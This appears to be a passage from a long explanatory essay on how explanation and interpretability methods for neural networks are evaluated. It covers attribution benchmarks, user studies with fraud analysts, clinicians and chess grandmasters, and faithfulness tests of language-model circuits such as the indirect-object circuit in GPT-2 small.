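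Both replies undermine the use of these checks to rank methods, though neither disputes that a map should depend on the model. Passing a check is weak evidence that a method is good if noise can also pass, and failing is more informative, provided the correct map should have changed.

### A dog that makes no difference

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built images for which they knew part of the correct explanation. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, pairing every object with every scene across 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the scene network stayed about 95% accurate, while the object network did no better than guessing.

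The same dog therefore matters a lot to one network and little or not at all to the other. Yang and Kim measured the difference:

contrast = average score of the object's pixels in the object network − their average score in the scene network

They used a difference because otherwise a method that never highlighted anything would look perfect on unimportant objects. Grad-CAM and the concept-based method TCAV had the highest contrast.

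In another test, they added a dog to a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's output was almost the same as without the dog. Most methods still gave the dog's area much higher scores in over 80% of the images. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, although the plain gradient had done poorly on contrast.

This benchmark has a firmer basis than most because Yang and Kim checked what their networks relied on instead of assuming it. But they tested only whether a map highlights unimportant things, so a method that misses important ones could still score well. They also could not guarantee that the results would hold for natural photographs. They proposed the benchmark as an easy check to run before experiments with people, which seems the right use for it.

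The results of these tests conflict even for the same three methods:

| Test | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Passes | Fails | Mixed |
| ROAR | No better than random | No better than random | No better than random |
| Dog with no effect | Usually not highlighted | Usually highlighted | Usually highlighted |
| Blurred patches | Worse | Better | Worse |

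Guided Backpropagation does badly in three of the four, but a researcher who ran only the last would recommend it.

### How "functionally-grounded" changed its meaning

Doshi-Velez and Kim treated functional measures such as sparsity as proxies for how good an explanation is for people. Deletion scores and randomisation checks instead measure whether an explanation is true to the model.

Some researchers then used the term "functionally-grounded evaluation" for measuring faithfulness. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's three categories by name. But it defines functionally-grounded evaluation as checking how well an explanation reflects the model, and treats it as another name for faithfulness.

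In the 2017 taxonomy, a functional test replaces a test with people, so the results of the two have to agree. Madsen and colleagues hold that the two kinds of test measure separate qualities and that an explanation needs both. They expect these qualities to conflict somewhat, because people want one or two causes and a network's output may have many. They treat sparsity, the typical functional measure in 2017, as something that makes an explanation easier for people to understand.

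Both definitions are reasonable, but confusing them could lead someone to mistake a good deletion score for evidence that people will understand the explanation. Usage still varies, and *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) counts both sparsity and faithfulness scores as functionally-grounded. It also criticises researchers for often optimising faithfulness without checking whether it is associated with usefulness in any application.

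### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is worth measuring separately from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones may produce very plausible text that is unrelated to the model's computation. Conversely, a printout of all of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody would find it convincing or even readable. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

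Good results on a real task don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The system would do well in an application-grounded test, and would deserve to if the only aim were to catch wrong answers, but it wouldn't help an engineer find out why the answers were wrong.

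Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should not ask people to judge faithfulness, since anyone who could judge it would already understand the model. They also thought it unproductive to call methods simply faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation leaves something out and critics will always find a counterexample. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Madsen and colleagues mention a suggestion that no attribution method can be faithful in general.

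### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build readable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin writes that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. A small linear model can be read directly from its weights, so it needs no separate explanation that could misrepresent its computation.

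Rudin also proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Rudin and colleagues (2021) discuss this burden of proof in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, and expect that black boxes would rarely meet it. The pneumonia records support this position, since the interpretable model there lost no accuracy.

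Jacovi and Goldberg reply that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives each word a weight when combining information. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation, until others found reasons to doubt that the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

That objection is weak against a short formula whose terms are all visible. But a formula can show exactly how a model works and still confuse people, as the visible weights did in the apartment experiments. If interpretability means that a human can understand the system, a readable model needs testing with people as much as a post-hoc explanation does.

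### Whether the scores match results with people

Automatic scores can rank the same explanation methods differently. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that process documents, compares the rankings from nine faithfulness scores. Five give similar rankings, but two show no correlation with any of the others.

Liedeker and colleagues compared seven automatic scores with people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. The explanations were for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, predicted heart disease or estimated obesity levels. Each of 167 people rated 12 explanations for qualities such as plausibility and detail. Across all the explanations, six of the seven scores, including sparsity, had almost no correlation with the combined rating, below 0.1 in absolute value. The seventh, which measures how clearly the changed case belongs to its new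 class, had a correlation of only 0.31.

The diversity score, which measures changes to unrelated features, correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms but positively for obesity. The researchers interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But 1 was the best rating and 4 the worst, so unless they reversed the scale, the negative correlation means that higher diversity went with better ratings.

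This is decent evidence against using any of these scores in place of ratings, but with only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Ratings are also a weak standard. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied.

The best evidence comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested what people could do with explanations that differed only in correctness. Colin and colleagues had earlier found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how well people predicted a model's output, but they compared real attribution methods, which also differ in appearance and complexity.

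The researchers drew wavy lines of 200 points and hid a peak or a valley 30 points wide in each. A simulated AI labelled the line A for a peak and B for a valley. The lines had many similar bumps, so people needed a heat map to know where to look. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighted area sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

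| Highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted less accurately at 70% correctness than at 85%. The drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference because most people were already close to guessing. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, some people predicted very well and others barely beat chance.

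A developer who improved a method from 55% to 70% could therefore report real progress in faithfulness without helping these users. Raising it from 70% to 85% would help some of them. These percentages are exact only because the researchers made the data and used no actual AI. A deletion score for a real network is an estimate and may be wrong. The researchers also tested only one kind of error, a slightly misplaced highlight, and people might cope better or worse with errors scattered across the whole line.

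## Experiments with professionals doing their own work, from 2021

Since 2021, researchers have run experiments with fraud analysts, doctors and chess grandmasters to test whether explanations help people do their jobs. To do this, they gave up the control that Baer and colleagues had over their data. These experiments come closest to what Doshi-Velez and Kim called application-grounded evaluation, though most used past or invented cases.

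### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with three professional analysts who check payments for an online shop. In their usual work, a model scores each payment for risk, and the analysts review those with inconclusive scores. In the experiment, they reviewed 1,300 past payments, half of them fraudulent.

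For the first 200 transactions, the analysts saw only the data, such as the shipping address and billing email. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the other 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

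The analysts were right about 62% of payments with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation. They were also slowest with the data alone. Jesus and colleagues write in the abstract that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but none of those gains was statistically significant. They chose their sample size to detect differences of about 15 percentage points, and the gains were between 5 and 9.

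The three methods often produced different explanations for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed features. LIME also listed the same feature for about 90% of payments, which may be why the analysts liked it least.

### The same analysts in a more realistic test

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the same shop. They lowered the share of fraud from 50% to 15%, the real rate among payments that analysts review. They also let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They used 500 payments for each condition.

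Two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the "explanation" listed random features. In the other, it listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured mistakes in money. From sales data and talks with the analysts, they estimated that a missed fraud costs the shop three times the value of the payment. Rejecting an honest customer carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. For a $100 payment, the costs are

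missed fraud: 3 × $100 = $300

rejected customer: 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80

Accuracy counts these mistakes equally. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and honest payments were worth the same on average, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the real analysts lost in any condition.

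The table compares the two experiments. The times in the second include a ten-minute penalty for each payment passed to a senior colleague.

| What analysts saw | 2021: correct | 2021: seconds | 2022: correct | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
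| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same, with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same, with irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the second experiment, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce lost revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Placebo explanations, which used random features, worked about as well as real ones. The analysts noticed the difference in quality, since they reported less confidence with the placebos. They said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but they lost the most revenue with LIME.

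Only the effect of the score reversed between the two experiments. The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The experiments disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they argue that these changes in design led to a drastically different conclusion. Amarasinghe and colleagues credit the first experiment with a statistically significant gain from explanations, but it found no significant gain over the score alone.

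The fraud rate may be part of the reason, since analysts who expect most payments to be honest will do badly on a sample that is half fraudulent. Chance may also have contributed, because the drop in the first experiment came from two groups of 200 payments and was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results cannot show how much each change mattered.

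Measuring results in money made a clearer difference. The score made analysts more accurate but hardly changed the revenue lost, because it mainly stopped them from rejecting honest customers, which costs less than accepting dishonest ones.

Both experiments introduced the conditions in a fixed order. In the second, the analysts saw SHAP explanations first and the placebos last. By then they may have learned to ignore explanations, which would make the placebos seem less time-consuming than they were. In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported giving up on explanations that didn't make sense, while another reported carefully checking them against the data.

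Despite these flaws, testing the score without an explanation was useful. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier study in which five anaesthetists got better at predicting dangerously low oxygen during surgery when they had a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. The study compared their performance only with their unaided judgment, so the improvement could have come entirely from the prediction.

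### Clinicians and bad advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested how several kinds of explanation affected clinicians' choice of antidepressants. Doshi-Velez was a co-author. In an online survey, 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose drugs for invented patients. Each made five choices without help and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model.

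The researchers made up the recommendations, and a third of them were deliberately bad. For example, one recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice, and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they picked.

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them. Always following the recommendation would have scored 0.667. The results for each kind of explanation were:

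| Explanation | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo ("based on patients' ICD-9 codes", which are diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules written by two experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendations were good, none of the explanations made a significant difference. Bad recommendations with a list of features led to significantly worse choices than no recommendation (0.262 against 0.357). This doesn't prove that the list made the choices worse, because bad recommendations with no explanation also led to a low score (0.298), and the difference between 0.262 and 0.298 was not significant.

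Many clinicians seem to have ignored the recommendations. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. Jacobs and colleagues presented every recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn how much to trust any one model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how clinicians respond to an unfamiliar system than about how they respond to one they use every day.

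Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

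Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

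Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points when they saw a model's predictions:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the heat maps, clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points they lost to the biased models, and that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped somewhat. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse with a biased model than with no AI.

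This fits the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which explanations did little to help people who had not been warned of a flaw. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone has to realise that the model is using bone density to estimate the patient's age, and that this is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia.

Newer evidence on medical images is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was significant. The review rated this as one of eight studies with a low risk of bias. But the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could account for some of the gain.

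### Teaching chess grandmasters

In the fraud and medical experiments, explanations were supposed to improve a decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim also thought people might want explanations simply to gain knowledge. Been Kim later helped run an experiment on this with some of the world's best chess players.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. AlphaZero is a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human. Before each move, it compares many possible continuations of the game.

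The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they wrote as a list of numbers v. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of the worse one. They then looked for the v that minimises

‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

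The first term adds up the absolute values of the numbers in v, so minimising it keeps most of them at zero. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the good line as in the bad one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produces many candidates, most of which may be useless or already familiar to people. The researchers kept a concept only if another AI system improved after being trained on examples of it, and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. Testing the concepts on an AI first is a functionally-grounded evaluation, and it meant the grandmasters did not have to study hundreds of unhelpful concepts.

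In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This plan takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. According to the first version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

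Schut and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and a proof of concept, which is fair. If each player had an even chance of improving by luck, all four would improve about one time in 16. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could also explain some of the improvement.

The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing AlphaZero reject the obvious attack several times, a strong player might start looking for quiet moves in every position. To rule this out, another group could study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the experiment doesn't show that the players would win more games.

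This positive result is still more interesting than most in the field because the participants were experts with little left to learn from other people. The explanation was also very simple. The grandmasters got only examples of good play, with no heat map or list of features, and worked out the ideas themselves.

### Why these experiments are rare

The three fraud analysts were the only ones available, and they took time away from their regular work to participate. With so few people, Amarasinghe and colleagues couldn't assign different analysts to different conditions, so they randomly assigned payments to conditions. The results support conclusions about how these three analysts handled payments, but not about analysts in general.

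Medical researchers have similar trouble. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a preregistered randomised experiment comparing several kinds of explanation, had only 23 to 30 physicians in each of its four groups. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) suggests that some participants rushed its questionnaire because understanding a model takes more time than they had. It also used invented patients to protect confidentiality, so participants couldn't examine anyone or notice visible signs of distress.

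Outcomes can take months to appear. A patient may try several antidepressants before one works, if any does, so Jacobs and colleagues judged clinicians' choices against specialists' opinions instead of patients' recovery. Amarasinghe and colleagues avoided the wait by using past payments, but had to assume that senior analysts are always right about the cases passed to them.

The fraud analysts also said that at work they receive regular feedback, including on payments they got wrong, which the experiment didn't give them.

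Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, propose screening explanations with software before asking experts to test them. They train a second model to find the right answer from the information an analyst would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't help that model, it probably contains little useful information for the task. On the fraud data, the method's results matched the analysts' disappointing ones. The method can't show whether people would use the information, so Chen and Talwalkar recommend using it to choose which explanations to test with experts, not to replace those tests.

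### The comparison with human explanations

Neither fraud experiment included the human-produced explanations that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted as a baseline. A senior analyst's note on why a payment looked suspicious would have been an obvious choice. The analysts themselves asked for something similar, because they wanted to know whether the highlighted features matched their team's past decisions.

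The experts' prescribing rules in the antidepressant experiment come closer, though they were general advice, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, rather than an expert's reasons for a particular recommendation. Clinicians did no better with the rules when the recommendation was good. When the recommendation was bad, they scored 0.327 with the rules and 0.262 with the list of features, but that difference was not significant either.

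*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) compared AI with human peers more directly. Intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the patient, they had no help, information from other doctors, an AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. This design can test whether an AI influences doctors more than their colleagues do. But the comparison still falls short of the 2017 baseline because information from colleagues isn't necessarily an explanation.

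Without that baseline, it is hard to tell why an explanation failed. If a senior analyst's notes hadn't helped the fraud analysts either, the problem would be the task, and better software wouldn't solve it.

### From one workplace to another

The fraud results may not apply to explanation methods in general, because they come from one shop, three analysts and one type of explanation. The analysts also saw only payments with uncertain model scores, and explanations may be less useful for these than for confident scores. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that other explanations might suit this task better.

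Chen and Talwalkar found some evidence for this in a simplified version of another job, matching papers to suitable reviewers. General-purpose explanations led participants to make worse decisions, although most found the highlights helpful. A tool designed for the task, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents without explaining the model, worked better than either those explanations or the model's score alone.

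The reply is a good reason not to reject every explanation method because of results from one shop. It is less convincing as a general defence of LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, because tests with clinicians also found little benefit from feature lists and heat maps. It also applies to favourable results, so a hospital can't assume that an explanation will work for its staff just because it worked somewhere else.

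Even the quality of the explanations can vary between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) tested a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. The researchers trained it at one hospital, used it at three, and compared the reliability of its explanations for two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostates of different sizes. The explanations for one group were more reliable than those for the other at the first hospital (0.54 against 0.47), equally reliable at the second (0.63 each), and less reliable at the third (0.58 against 0.63).

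## How circuit research tests its claims, from 2020

The doctors and fraud analysts needed explanations that would help with the next case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know what computation a network has learned, even if nobody has a use for the answer yet. Many of them study circuits. A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a neural network that, they claim, carries out a particular computation.

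### Neural networks as a subject for natural science

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made the case for this kind of research. They worked at OpenAI and had spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons, the small units of a network. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

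- Networks contain features that people can understand, such as detectors for curves or dog heads. A feature may be one neuron or a combination of several.
- The weights that connect features form circuits, and people can understand these too.
- Similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for this.

One of their circuits detects cars. A neuron partway through the network responds when earlier neurons detect windows at the top of an area and wheels at the bottom. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, so an experiment can show that a claim about the circuit is false. If a researcher swaps the window weights with the wheel weights, this neuron should respond most to wheels above windows.

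In the essay *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability had no agreed way to judge results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, both of which tend to measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues wanted to judge claims about a network by whether the claims are true, as biologists do with claims about an organism. In a forum post about the essay, also titled *Zoom In*, Evan Hubinger describes Olah's belief that machine learning should seek understanding "first and foremost", as the natural sciences do.

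Olah and colleagues defended research that is still qualitative by comparing it to early microscopy. Scientists neglected the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what it showed, including the first picture of a cell. This history also supports a broader argument that a study of usefulness can only test tasks somebody has already thought of, which may not include a discovery's most valuable use. A user study with seventeenth-century physicians would probably have found microscopes useless, because nobody yet knew that microbes cause disease. Doshi-Velez and Kim left room for this view by including scientific understanding, where people want the explanation for its own sake, among their five situations.

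The analogy's weakness is that it relies on an instrument that worked. Olah and colleagues mention that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, was badly wrong about how cells form. Researchers who put off the question of usefulness therefore need another way to find out when they are wrong. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that the field relied too much on intuitions from individual examples, which had already led to some misleading conclusions.

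Olah and colleagues' best evidence goes well beyond such intuitions. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. When they rotated an image, for instance, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original.

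Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, a researcher has to work out 25 possible relationships from a single weight.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. They studied how the model completes sentences like this one:

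*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A person could get the answer by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that seem to do roughly this, in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
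2. At the end of the sentence, a second group of heads uses that record to steer a third group away from "John".
3. The third group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. Two of these classes help detect the repetition, and another makes the correct answer less likely, perhaps to prevent overconfident predictions.

Wang and colleagues found the last class, which they named backup name movers, by accident. They tested whether a head matters by removing its contribution and measuring how the output changed. When they removed all the name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, but its preference for the right name dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over their function.

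Removing a head by setting its output to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the model rely on the head's usual level of activity. The researchers instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with three different names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next.

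### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with three criteria, all based on the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". F(M) is the average difference for the whole model, and F(C) is the average when they removed every head outside the circuit C. F(M) was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

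A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model, so that this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. Wang and colleagues therefore credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't reveal a missing backup. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful, although it would leave out half of the explanation. If a researcher then removed that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail and the model would still work. A circuit is complete if this never happens, which means that for every set K of its parts the following gap is small:

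|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Even counting only whole heads, 26 heads form about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which they built up K one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. This percentage matches the faithfulness score only by coincidence, and here a high number is bad.

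The third criterion, minimality, checks for parts that do nothing. For each part v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every part passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, and the results show why one score is not enough. This circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random sets of parts showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, although the most demanding search found similarly large gaps in both.

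They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", it should make more mistakes when "Mary" appears twice as well. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John lowered the figure to 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The result is still good evidence for the circuit, because it confirmed a specific prediction about sentences they had not used to find the circuit.

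### Different ways to remove a part

The figure of 87% depends heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices researchers make in such a test. For example, they can remove whole heads or only the connections between them, and they can replace a part's activity with zero, an average or its value on another sentence. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

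When they retested the circuit from GPT-2 small in other reasonable ways, some scores were above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative score means it prefers the wrong one. The version of the test that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit removed connections and distinguished between word positions, and its typical score was well over 100%.

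Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the whole model and 3 for the circuit on one sentence, and 0.5 for the model and 1 for the circuit on another. These invented numbers give two different scores:

Average first: (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

Percentages first: (75% + 200%) / 2 = 138%

Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score on their data too. The score also varied widely between sentences, reaching tens of thousands of percent on some, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

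Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to differences in what the tests measure. They studied a tiny model that other researchers had built from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the positions and makes the model fail, so by this test the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing, so by this second test it doesn't belong. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zeroing connections but searched for it by replacing activity, and had concluded that their three search methods were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues did both steps the same way, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

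Miller and colleagues write, "The ablation partly determines the task", where ablation means removing a part of the model. Hooker and colleagues had met a related problem when they deleted pixels, since accuracy could drop just because the altered picture looked strange. Circuit scores from different ablations can differ and still be correct, as a drug trial can give different results against a placebo and against an older drug. But a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher reports what replaced the missing parts and why.

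A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the sentences used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits on variants of the same naming task. One automatic method found a circuit using sentences with two people. The circuit's faithfulness was poor even on those sentences, at 0.07, and fell to −0.62 on sentences with three people.

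### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed many of these choices so that researchers could compare methods for finding circuits. Its four tasks are the naming task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four language models and pairs each input with a fixed altered version, which supplies the replacement activity. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on test data they can't see.

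Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the altered input, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the whole model's, and 0 means that the circuit recovers none of it.

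They also noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes, to find the parts that help with a task and to find every part that affects the output, including harmful ones. The benchmark measures these separately. Both measures use circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and plot f against size. The first measure is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Some results on the second measure were:

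| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replacing connections one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Fast estimate of the same effects | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| More careful estimate (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, an estimate beat the exact calculation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran the exact method on fewer examples, since it is so slow. The exact method also measures each connection alone, but the effect of removing many together may not be the sum of their separate effects.

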